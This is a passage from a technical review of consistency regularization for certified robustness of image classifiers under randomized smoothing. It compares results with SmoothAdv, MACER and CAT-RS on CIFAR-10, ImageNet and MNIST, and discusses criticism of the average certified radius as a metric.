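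|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.926 | 1.657 | 1.740 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 1.666 | 1.756 |
| 8 | 0.929 | 1.667 | 1.762 |

Training with eight noisy copies per image takes about four times as much compute as training with two, so two is the sensible choice. The ablation omits a useful control, noise augmentation with two copies per image and no consistency term, so some of the gain over augmentation could come from the extra copy.

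The effect of λ depends on the version of the loss. These results are also for σ = 1.0, with clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 in percent:

| λ | Equal weights: ACR | Clean | Radius 2.0 | Entropy weight 0.5: ACR | Clean | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.620 | 96.4 | 32.6 | 1.619 | 96.3 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 1.707 | 96.0 | 38.7 | 1.714 | 96.0 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 1.741 | 95.0 | 41.8 | 1.740 | 95.0 | 41.9 |
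| 10 | 1.743 | 94.2 | 42.7 | 1.735 | 94.1 | 42.4 |
| 20 | 1.750 | 92.5 | 44.2 | 1.720 | 93.0 | 42.1 |
| 25 | 1.737 | 90.5 | 44.8 | 1.226 | 73.2 | 27.4 |
| 30 | 1.713 | 87.4 | 45.6 | 0.846 | 44.9 | 17.1 |
| 35 | 1.654 | 81.6 | 45.3 | – | – | – |
| 40 | 0.432 | 11.3 | 11.3 | – | – | – |
| 50 | – | – | – | 0.456 | 15.2 | 11.8 |

Most of the gain comes from raising λ from 0 to 1, which adds 6 to 7 points of certified accuracy at radius 2.0 and lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point. In the equal-weight version, raising λ from 5 to 20 adds another 2.4 points at radius 2.0 but lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

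### Classifiers A and B again

The two classifiers that cross-entropy ranked the wrong way round show what the consistency term can correct. Classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, and classifier B gives it 0.99 on 80% of the copies and 0.2 on the rest. Their losses are:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.45 |
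| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Consistency loss (KL divergence + entropy) | 0.67 | 0.90 |

B's label loss is 0.18 lower than A's, but its consistency loss is 0.23 higher, so A has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 0.8. The entropy term penalizes A's low confidence, even though that doesn't reduce its certified radius, but the penalty for disagreement among B's noisy predictions is larger.

These figures use the exact mean prediction. Training uses only a few copies, which hides part of B's disagreement. With two copies, B gives the same prediction on both 68% of the time, and those draws add nothing to the KL term. The expected losses in the equal-weight version are:

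| Noisy copies (m) | A's consistency loss | B's consistency loss | Total loss is lower for A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.52 | never |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | λ is above 4.6 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.81 | λ is above 1.4 |
| Exact mean | 0.67 | 0.90 | λ is above 0.8 |

With two copies, the recommended setting, the equal-weight loss is lower for B than for A at every λ. The published version corrects this by setting the entropy weight to 0.5. The total loss with two copies is then lower for A once λ exceeds about 1.5. Jeong and Shin use λ values from 5 to 20 with noise augmentation.

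The two versions nevertheless performed almost equally well on MNIST at λ = 5, so this reversal may matter little in practice.

### Constant classifiers

Like the stability term, the consistency term does not rule out a network that gives the same output for every image. The bound on fragile answers does not rule it out either, because all of the network's errors count as clean errors and the bound is therefore zero.

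This failure occurred in the experiments at λ = 40, where the equal-weight network had a certified accuracy of 11.3% at every radius listed. A classifier that returned "1" for every MNIST test image would have the same accuracy, because 1,135 of the 10,000 images show that digit. With the maximum radius of 3.8 on each correct image, it would also have the observed ACR of 0.43.

Jeong and Shin regard this as desirable in a setting that trades accuracy for robustness, since the robust extreme of that trade-off is a classifier with the maximum radius everywhere. They see λ as a parameter to tune. Their reply is reasonable for moderate λ, where accuracy changes gradually. It is less convincing near the point of failure, where the equal-weight network's clean accuracy fell from 81.6% at λ = 35 to 11.3% at λ = 40. Classifiers beyond that point have no practical use, and the safe range has to be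 found by experiment.

The entropy term probably contributes more to the collapse than consistency does. At λ = 100, training with the KL form still gave a clean accuracy of 92.7%, and training with the squared difference gave 91.5%. This is expected because, when a network's predictions are close to uniform, a slight dependence on the image reduces the label loss in proportion to its size, while the disagreement it causes grows only with its square. Some dependence on the image therefore lowers the total loss at any λ.

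When the entropy term is included with equal weight and λ = 40, a network that gives each digit a probability of 0.1 has a total loss of 94. Giving nearly all the probability to "1" for every image cuts this to about 8. A working classifier has a lower total loss only if its average consistency loss is below about 0.2.

This explains why collapse is possible but not why it happens at a particular λ. The constant solution reduces the loss by a similar amount at λ = 20, where training succeeded. The calculation also does not explain why accuracy fell to 15% at λ = 50 in the published version, which keeps the entropy weight at 0.5.

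It also casts doubt on the earlier explanation for the failures of stability training. For a network whose predictions do not vary with the noise, the equal-weight consistency loss and the cross-entropy form of the stability loss are equal. Yet on CIFAR-10 stability training failed at λ = 5, while equal-weight consistency regularization still worked at λ = 20, so the entropy penalty cannot be the whole cause.

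### Consistency on images the network gets wrong

Dropping the condition g(x) = y from the bound also means that the network can lower the consistency loss by predicting a wrong class more consistently under noise. If g misclassifies an image, increasing p_A lowers both the bound and the consistency loss but does not improve certified accuracy.

Suppose that an image has two possible classes and that noise often hides the evidence for the true one. The exact losses in the equal-weight version for three patterns of prediction are:

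| Probability of the true class | Label loss | Consistency loss | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 45% of copies, 0.1 on 55% | 1.31 | 1.20 | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 on every copy | 2.30 | 0.33 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 on every copy | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The label loss limits the problem to some extent. For any λ, the total loss is 2.2 lower when the network is firmly right than when it is firmly wrong. If the network can learn to recognize the image under noise, training should push it toward the correct prediction.

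If the network cannot do that, its predictions can either keep varying with the noise or consistently favor a wrong class, and the second option gives a lower loss once λ exceeds about 1.1. The same can happen to an image that g classifies correctly by a narrow margin. If the true class had 55% of the votes instead of 45%, consistently predicting a wrong class would still give a lower loss than varying predictions once λ exceeded about 1.4, and the smoothed classifier would then misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

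Sun and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10. Base classifiers trained with consistency regularization or several rival methods got more images right on almost every noisy copy, and more images wrong on almost every copy, than those trained with noise augmentation. Augmentation did best on the images in between. They warn that a face-recognition system trained with consistency regularization or one of these rival methods could have a high ACR and yet never learn some difficult faces.

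They also measured how strongly each image influences the network's weights, by the average length of its gradient at σ = 0.5. Under augmentation, the gradient was 2.2 times as long for hard images, which the network misclassified on most noisy copies, as for easy ones. The ratio was 1.3 under consistency regularization and 1.0 under SmoothAdv. Consistency regularization therefore shifts training towards easy images, though less than SmoothAdv does. Gradient length is only a rough measure of influence, because gradients from different images can cancel out.

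On MNIST, the trade-off looks favourable at moderate λ. At σ = 1.0 and λ = 5, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose by more than 9 points. At σ = 0.25, where the task is easier, clean accuracy rose from 99.2% to 99.5%. The label loss and a careful choice of λ therefore limit the damage, but images that are already difficult for the network are most at risk.

### Consistency losses in semi-supervised learning

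Before Jeong and Shin applied a consistency loss to smoothing, such losses were already common in semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes the simplest method, the Π-model. It perturbs each unlabelled image at random, penalizes the squared difference between the network's predictions, and adds this penalty to the classification loss on the labelled images. Athiwaratkun and colleagues describe two other methods. Mean Teacher takes its target from a second network whose weights are a running average of the first network's, and virtual adversarial training perturbs the image in the direction that changes the prediction most.

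The formulas are similar, but they serve different purposes. In semi-supervised learning, the consistency loss lets the network learn from unlabelled images, with the aim of higher accuracy on clean images, so researchers choose perturbations that keep the images looking natural, such as small shifts and flips. Athiwaratkun and colleagues remark that Gaussian noise generally moves an image away from natural images, which makes it less suitable. In randomized smoothing, every image has a label and the base classifier runs only on images with Gaussian noise. The consistency loss therefore has to use the same noise, and its aim is a high p_A.

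### SmoothAdv and MACER

SmoothAdv (Salman et al.) searches within a set distance of each training image for the change that most lowers the true class's average probability over noisy copies. It then trains the classifier on noisy copies of the changed image. MACER (Zhai et al.) trains the classifier so that its average probabilities over noisy copies give the correct class. For images where they do, it also increases an approximate certified radius calculated from those averages.

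Both methods replace the vote with F̂, the average of the class probabilities. Jeong and Shin object that this rules out good solutions, because a base classifier can have a large certified radius without high confidence. For example, at σ = 0.5, putting the averaged probabilities of classifiers A and B (0.6 and 0.832) into the radius formula gives 0.13 for A and 0.48 for B. Their certified radii are 1.9 and 0.42, so the approximation ranks them in the wrong order.

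MACER partly fixes this by multiplying the network's raw class scores by a factor before converting them to probabilities, which brings each probability closer to a vote of 0 or 1. With a factor of 16, which Jeong and Shin used for MACER on MNIST, the approximate radii become 1.5 for A and 0.42 for B, which puts them in the right order.

Consistency regularization also relies on soft probabilities. Its label loss is ordinary cross-entropy, its target is F̂, and its entropy term penalizes A for low confidence. But it also penalizes disagreement directly, so a network can lower the loss by making its predictions more consistent across noise samples, without raising its average confidence.

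In Jeong and Shin's plot of margins under noise, consistency regularization gave lower but more uniform margins than the other methods. MACER's margins ranged over hundreds of units, while those in the comparison with SmoothAdv ranged over about a dozen. A reviewer of their paper objected that a margin in the output is not a distance in the input. This matters little here because the certified radius depends only on the share of noisy copies with a positive margin. A more serious limitation is that the plot covers only one MNIST image.

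The consistency term can be added to any loss that reduces the clean error, and Jeong and Shin combine it with SmoothAdv as well as with noise augmentation. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, it raised SmoothAdv's mean ACR over five runs from 1.779 to 1.816. At σ = 0.25 it made no difference, perhaps because SmoothAdv was already close to the best ACR the network could reach.

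## Certified accuracy at each noise level, with and without consistency regularization

Jeong and Shin measured what the consistency term adds to noise augmentation on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST. They kept the image networks and the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues:

- **CIFAR-10:** a ResNet-110, trained for 150 passes through the training set and certified on the full test set of 10,000 images.
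- **ImageNet:** a ResNet-50, trained for 90 passes and certified on 500 images.
- **MNIST:** LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained for 90 passes and certified on the 10,000 test images.

Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the input, and the training noise always equalled the smoothing noise σ. Jeong and Shin reused comparison networks that earlier researchers had released where they could, so the two networks in a pair may differ in more than the consistency term.

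The results come in two versions because the preprint and the published paper weight the entropy term differently, so the same λ gives a different loss in each. Rows in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables use the preprint's equal weights unless marked "published".

### CIFAR-10

The columns after ACR give certified accuracy in percent at each radius:

| σ and training | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
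|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, augmentation | 0.424 | 76.6 | 61.2 | 42.2 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, consistency, λ = 10 (published) | 0.544 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 57.4 | 43.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, consistency, λ = 20 | 0.551 | 75.9 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 46.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, augmentation | 0.525 | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 0.5, consistency, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 50.9 | 43.8 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 0 |
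| 0.5, consistency, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 48.7 | 43.4 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 0 |
| 1.0, augmentation | 0.542 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.0, consistency, λ = 10 | 0.727 | 47.1 | 42.7 | 38.1 | 33.5 | 29.2 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| 1.0, consistency, λ = 20 | 0.742 | 43.8 | 40.1 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 28.4 | 21.7 | 16.3 |

Consistency regularization with λ = 20 raises ACR by 30% at σ = 0.25, 40% at σ = 0.5 and 37% at σ = 1.0, but lowers clean accuracy by 0.7, 6.7 and 3.4 points. The benefit is largest at large radii. At σ = 0.5, regularization adds 5.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 18.7 points at radius 1.5, where certified accuracy more than triples.

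Gaussian augmentation alone has higher certified accuracy only at small radii. Interpolating between the listed radii gives a crossing point for λ = 20 of about 0.03 for σ = 0.25, 0.29 for σ = 0.5 and 0.2 for σ = 1.0.

At σ = 0.5, λ = 10 is a better choice than λ = 20 for most purposes. It gives 94% of the ACR gain and lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points instead of 6.7. The λ = 20 network has higher certified accuracy only beyond a radius of about 0.8. At σ = 1.0, that radius is about 1.6.

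The published loss performs similarly, with best ACRs of 0.552 (λ = 20), 0.720 (λ = 10) and 0.756 (λ = 10) at the three noise levels. With λ = 5 at σ = 1.0, it has higher certified accuracy than Gaussian augmentation alone at every listed radius, and its clean accuracy is 48.1%.

The baseline figures at σ = 1.0 may come from only 500 test images. Jeong and Shin write that they certified the full test set, but all ten figures in their augmentation row at this noise level are multiples of 0.2. This would always happen with 500 images, but with 10,000 images and rounding to one decimal place, it would happen in only about one row in a thousand. If the figures do come from 500 images, the clean accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which makes the crossing point at σ = 1.0 uncertain, but the gains at radii of 1.0 and 1.5 are several times the standard error.

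### ImageNet and MNIST

On ImageNet, ACR rose by 10% at σ = 0.5 and by 15% at σ = 1.0 with λ = 10, and clean accuracy fell by 3 points each time:

| σ and training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, augmentation | 0.733 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, consistency, λ = 10 | 0.809 | 54 | 48 | 41 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, consistency, λ = 5 (published) | 0.822 | 55 | 50 | 44 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
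| 1.0, augmentation | 0.875 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| 1.0, consistency, λ = 10 | 1.008 | 41 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 25 | 22 | 18 |
| 1.0, consistency, λ = 5 (published) | 0.982 | 41 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 21 | 17 |

One percentage point is five images, so the loss in clean accuracy is about 15 images, and the differences at radii 0.5 and 1.0 for σ = 1.0 are too small to interpret. The 8-point gain at radius 1.5 for σ = 0.5 is about 40 images and is more trustworthy. Jeong and Shin did not train an ImageNet network at σ = 0.25.

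The MNIST results use the published loss, with λ = 10 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 5 at the other two levels:

| σ and training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, augmentation | 0.911 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, consistency | 0.928 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, augmentation | 1.553 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 67.3 | 0 | 0 |
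| 0.5, consistency | 1.657 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 93.0 | 78.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0, augmentation | 1.620 | 96.4 | 91.4 | 87.0 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| 1.0, consistency | 1.740 | 95.0 | 89.7 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 63.6 | 41.7 | 20.3 |

At σ = 0.25, consistency regularization had little room to improve on augmentation, which already reached 0.911 of a possible 0.95. At σ = 0.5, consistency improved certified accuracy at every radius without lowering clean accuracy. At σ = 1.0, augmentation was slightly better up to a radius of about 1.0, a much larger radius than on CIFAR-10.

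Jeong and Shin repeated the training only on MNIST. Over five runs, consistency regularization raised the mean ACR by 0.017, 0.097 and 0.119 at the three noise levels, and the standard deviation between runs was at most about 0.002.

### SmoothAdv, MACER and training time

SmoothAdv has several settings that affect its results, and Salman and colleagues had trained hundreds of networks to find good ones. Jeong and Shin therefore compared their method both with SmoothAdv at one fixed setting and with the best released network for each noise level. The CIFAR-10 table gives ACR, with clean accuracy in brackets:

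| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.551 (75.9%) | 0.737 (59.0%) | 0.742 (43.8%) |
| MACER | 0.531 (79.5%) | 0.691 (64.2%) | 0.744 (41.4%) |
| SmoothAdv, fixed setting | – | 0.689 (64.4%) | 0.682 (50.2%) |
| SmoothAdv, best network | 0.544 (73.4%) | 0.717 (53.1%) | 0.785 (45.6%) |
| SmoothAdv with consistency | 0.555 (73.3%) | 0.716 (52.7%) | 0.799 (45.2%) |

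Consistency regularization with noise augmentation had a higher average certified radius (ACR) than SmoothAdv or MACER at the two lower noise levels. At σ = 1.0, the best SmoothAdv network had higher certified accuracy than consistency regularization at every radius. At σ = 0.25, MACER had higher certified accuracy than consistency regularization at small radii (69.0% compared with 67.5% at radius 0.25) but lower certified accuracy at radius 0.75 (40.6% compared with 46.9%). On ImageNet, SmoothAdv had slightly higher ACRs than consistency regularization, at 0.825 and 1.040.

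Adding consistency regularization to the best SmoothAdv network raised ACR from 0.785 to 0.799 at σ = 1.0. Certified accuracy rose by at most 0.7 points at any single radius. In the published version, the same combination reached an ACR of 0.816, but clean accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.7% and certified accuracy improved only beyond a radius of about 1.0.

Consistency has a clearer advantage in training cost. Jeong and Shin timed each method on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using one Titan X graphics card:

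| Training | Hours | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 4.6 | 2.9 GB |
| Augmentation with consistency | 8.7 | 2.9 GB |
| MACER | 14.1 | 9.4 GB |
| SmoothAdv | 23.1 | 3.0 GB |

The second noisy copy accounts for nearly all the extra time over augmentation. SmoothAdv takes longer because it also searches for an adversarial perturbation at each training step. The 23.1 hours exclude the search for good settings. The times come from separate implementations, so some of the difference may be due to the code.

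### Smaller networks

At σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a ResNet-20 and a DenseNet-40. The table again gives ACR and clean accuracy:

| Training | ResNet-20 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.524 (67.0%) | 0.494 (65.0%) |
| Consistency, λ = 10 (published) | 0.686 (60.5%) | 0.661 (59.1%) |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.699 (56.7%) | 0.679 (54.2%) |
| MACER | 0.661 (63.0%) | 0.641 (62.0%) |
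| SmoothAdv, fixed setting | 0.692 (63.0%) | 0.671 (61.6%) |
| SmoothAdv, best setting for ResNet-110 | 0.682 (50.8%) | 0.659 (49.4%) |

Consistency regularization again achieves a higher ACR than augmentation on both networks, but λ = 20 now lowers clean accuracy by more than 10 points. SmoothAdv at its fixed setting comes within 0.01 of the same ACR, with clean accuracy 6 to 7 points higher. It also beats the published version of consistency regularization on both measures. On these networks, SmoothAdv looks like the better method if its training time is acceptable. Jeong and Shin instead emphasize that their λ transferred between architectures, while SmoothAdv's best settings for ResNet-110 did not.

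### The case against the average certified radius

Much of the evidence so far consists of ACRs, which Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon. They prove that on any classification problem, a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR. If there are K classes, the most common one covers at least 1/K of the test inputs, and the constant classifier receives the maximum radius on each. Its ACR is therefore at least

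(σ/K)Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

where n is the number of noisy copies per input. This grows without limit as n increases.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0 and the usual 100,000 copies, the formula gives a constant classifier an ACR of 0.38. This is 70% of the augmentation network's ACR, even though the network has nearly five times the clean accuracy.

The ranking can also flip more than once as the number of samples grows. In the two-class example from the first section, the constant classifier leads with 50 samples per input, trails narrowly with 100 and leads again with 200.

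The same bias affects ordinary networks, because a small increase in p_A adds over a thousand times as much to the radius near the sampling ceiling as it does near p_A = 0.5. A training method can therefore raise ACR by increasing p_A further on easy images while neglecting difficult ones.

To test how far this can go, Sun and colleagues started from noise augmentation and made three changes:

1. Partway through training, they discarded every image that the network classified correctly on too few noisy copies. The threshold was 50% at σ = 0.25 and 40% at the other levels.
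2. They trained more often on the remaining images with larger estimated radii.
3. They altered each noise vector, without changing its length, to look for noise that made the network misclassify the image.

The first step removed 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0. The resulting networks had average certified radii (ACRs) of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, respectively, still higher than those of every other method tested. On ImageNet, without the second change, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best competing method's ACR gain over Gaussian augmentation.

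At σ = 1.0, discarding images alone raised ACR from 0.534 to 0.665, but clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%. The ACR gain was more than half as large as the gain from consistency regularization in the same comparison.

The experiment shows that ACR can rise without better performance on difficult images, but the gains may still be worth having. At σ = 0.25, discarding images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues also accept that the field has made progress at large radii.

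Their objection matters because researchers have relied on ACR to claim progress. They surveyed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that changed the base classifier and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten, including Jeong and Shin's, based that claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### The gains at fixed radii

Because ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, the earlier CIFAR-10 results show which radii produce the gain. At σ = 0.5 and λ = 20, about three quarters of the increase in ACR from 0.525 to 0.737 comes from radii above 1.0. Radii below 0.5 contribute nothing overall, because the accuracy lost at radii near zero cancels the accuracy gained closer to 0.5.

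Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a radius first and then comparing the best certified accuracy that each method reaches there at any σ. They also trained a stronger augmentation baseline, with four noisy copies of each image at every step. Applying their recommendation to CIFAR-10 gives these certified accuracies:

| Radius | Augmentation, Jeong and Shin's baseline | Augmentation, four copies | Consistency | Gain over four copies |
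|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% | −5.5 |
| 0.25 | 61.2% | 66.7% | 67.4% | +0.7 |
| 0.5 | 42.8% | 50.0% | 57.5% | +7.5 |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 34.0% | 46.0% | +12.0 |
| 1.0 | 22.0% | 23.8% | 35.9% | +12.1 |
| 1.5 | 14.0% | 13.1% | 22.9% | +9.8 |
| 2.0 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 16.6% | +10.6 |

Sun and colleagues measured the consistency figures themselves. Most of the improvement at radii of 0.5 and above remains, and none of it depends on ACR. The improvement at radius 0.25 nearly disappears, and clean accuracy falls by more than it does in Jeong and Shin's tables. For scale, a radius of 0.25 covers a change of about one brightness level in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, and a radius of 1.0 covers about 4.6 levels.

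The stronger baseline also mostly fills a gap in Jeong and Shin's ablations, which never tested extra noisy copies without the consistency term. Against this baseline, the ACR advantage of consistency falls from 0.123 to 0.061 at σ = 0.25 and from 0.191 to 0.154 at σ = 0.5, but does not fall at σ = 1.0. Extra copies therefore explain a good part of the gain under light noise but not under heavy noise. The comparison favors augmentation, which processes four copies per image, while consistency usually uses two.

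The same comparison on ImageNet gives a smaller gain. At radius 0.5, the best augmentation network certifies 49.4% of images and the best consistency network certifies 50.2%, a difference of four images. The corresponding figures are 37.2% and 44.0% at radius 1.0, and 19.4% and 24.2% at radius 2.0.

For uses where the number of samples may change, Sun and colleagues propose reporting the share of test inputs with p_A above each value from 0.5 to 1. One network is better than another for any number of samples only if its share is higher at every value. Consistency regularization does not meet this condition against four-copy augmentation at any noise level. At σ = 0.5, the two curves meet at a radius of 0.25, which corresponds to a p_A of about 0.69. Augmentation classifies more images with a p_A below that value.

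### Where the two methods now stand

Consistency regularization is no longer the strongest training method for an ordinary ResNet. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it reached ACRs of 0.547, 0.716 and 0.757, within 0.005 of the published values. CAT-RS, a later method that uses different losses for easy and hard images, reached 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815. The difference in certified accuracy at a fixed radius is often modest. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS led by 0.2 points at radius 0.5 and by 2.6 points at radius 1.0.

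Recent papers often copy the older results instead of rerunning the methods, which can mislead. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, list these certified accuracies for CIFAR-10:

| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 83.0% | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistency | 77.8% | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
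| Lei and colleagues | 83.6% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |

The consistency row lists the highest published value at each radius. Its last two values match those of Jeong and Shin's networks that combine consistency regularization with SmoothAdv. The published networks that combine it with Gaussian augmentation alone reached 46.7% and 36.2% at those radii. The row therefore overstates the simpler method's accuracy there by about 2 points, enough to place it ahead of the new method at radius 0.75.

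The ImageNet baselines have a different problem, because the table compares clean accuracy across different noise levels. At equal noise, consistency regularization lowered clean accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The 12-point gap in the table, between 67% for augmentation and 55% for consistency, is larger because the augmentation figure comes from a network at σ = 0.25, and Jeong and Shin trained no ImageNet network at that level.

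Lei and colleagues also use a form of the consistency loss to fine-tune a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Training the transformer from scratch with this loss was difficult, but it worked after a separate pre-training stage. Their largest ImageNet model reached 51.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 44% for the 2020 consistency network.

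Diffusion-denoised classifiers, which use a generative model to remove the noise before classification, outperform consistency regularization by much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, such a classifier certified 64% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, 20 points more than consistency regularization. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, its certified accuracies were 76.4%, 69.0%, 59.8% and 47.2% at radii from 0 to 0.75, less than 2 points above the 2020 consistency results at each radius. The paper's ACRs are too high to match these accuracies, so it is safer to rely on the accuracies.

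*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) omits both older methods and compares its results only with two methods based on diffusion denoising. The choice of baselines in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) leaves the size of its advance unclear. It reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, at least 5.2 points above its baselines, but the 2020 consistency network had already reached 46.7%. The newer classifier has much higher clean accuracy, at 85.4%. It also certifies 8.5% of images at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25, where the standard ceiling on the radius is 0.95, so its certificates are not directly comparable with the older ones.

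Papers that propose a new certification method rather than a new training method still usually use noise augmentation as the baseline. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, for example, compares its method with standard smoothing of networks trained with noise augmentation.

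## Consistency that varies by example or acts on internal features

Jeong and Shin's loss applies the same agreement requirement to every training image, even those the network cannot recognize under noise. It also compares only the network's output class probabilities. Later researchers changed both aspects, and others tried agreement losses in private training and with non-Gaussian noise.

### Confidence-aware training

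Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, adjust the loss for each image to how well the network currently classifies it under noise. For an image x with label y, their method, CAT-RS, repeats these steps:

1. Draw m = 4 noisy copies and find p̂, the share that the network classifies correctly.
2. Draw a number J from a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability p̂. This simulates how many of four copies the network would get right at its current rate.
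3. Sort the four cross-entropy losses, add up the J smallest (or just the smallest if J is 0), and divide by m. This gives L_low.
4. If J = m, add λ times a worst-case loss, L_high.

The total is

L = L_low + λ · 1[J = m] · L_high,

where 1[J = m] is 1 if J equals m and 0 otherwise. The worst-case loss is

L_high = max over i, and over ε* within distance 1 of ε_i, of KL(ŷ ‖ F(x + ε*)).

For a hard image, L_low leaves out the noisy copies with the largest losses. Jeong and colleagues argue that noise hides the class in some copies, so a network could fit those copies only by memorizing them.

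By contrast, if the network is right on 99.9% of noisy copies of an easy image, random draws almost never include one that it gets wrong. To find such copies, L_high uses four gradient steps to shift each noise vector towards a larger loss. SmoothAdv also looks for a harmful change, but it changes the image and keeps the noise fixed.

A second network, trained with noise augmentation at σ = 0.25, classifies 10,000 noisy copies of x, and the target ŷ is the share of votes each class receives. A target of 95% "cat", for example, does not push the network being trained towards unlimited confidence.

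Four copies give only a rough estimate of difficulty, so the division between easy and hard images is gradual. The binomial distribution gives these averages:

| Noisy copies that f classifies correctly | Losses counted in L_low, out of 4 | Chance that L_high applies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 17% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 75% |
| 99% | 4.0 | 97% |

### Gains over plain consistency, and their cost

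On CIFAR-10, Jeong and colleagues compared CAT-RS with Jeong and Shin's best published networks. The table gives the change in ACR and in certified accuracy (in percentage points) at each radius:

| σ | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.010 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.5 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | +0.037 | −2.0 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.3 | +4.3 | – |
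| 1.0 | +0.059 | −3.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +2.7 |

At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS is slightly better at every radius. At the higher noise levels, it is somewhat less accurate at small radii and more accurate at large ones. At σ = 0.5, it raises the mean ACR over five runs from 0.717 to 0.753, with standard deviations of about 0.003, so the gain is not due to chance.

On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, ACR rose from 0.982 to 1.071. Clean accuracy rose from 41% to 44%, which equals the clean accuracy with noise augmentation. Certified accuracy rose by about 3 points, or about 15 of the 500 test images, at every listed radius from 1.0 to 3.5.

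CAT-RS was also more accurate on CIFAR-10 images with distortions such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. At σ = 0.25, its mean accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 65.6% for plain consistency regularization and 64.4% for Gaussian augmentation. These figures are less certain because Jeong and colleagues tested only 100 images for each type and severity of distortion.

Training took 25.3 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.7 for plain consistency and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. Jeong and colleagues attribute the extra time to the additional noisy copies and the search for harmful noise, so the total probably excludes the time needed to compute ŷ. Computing it requires 500 million predictions for the 50,000 training images, which would add about 21 hours at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for certification. Using ŷ seems to help only slightly, since replacing it with the true label in a test on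 a ResNet-20 lowered ACR from 0.710 to 0.701.

### What happens to the hard images

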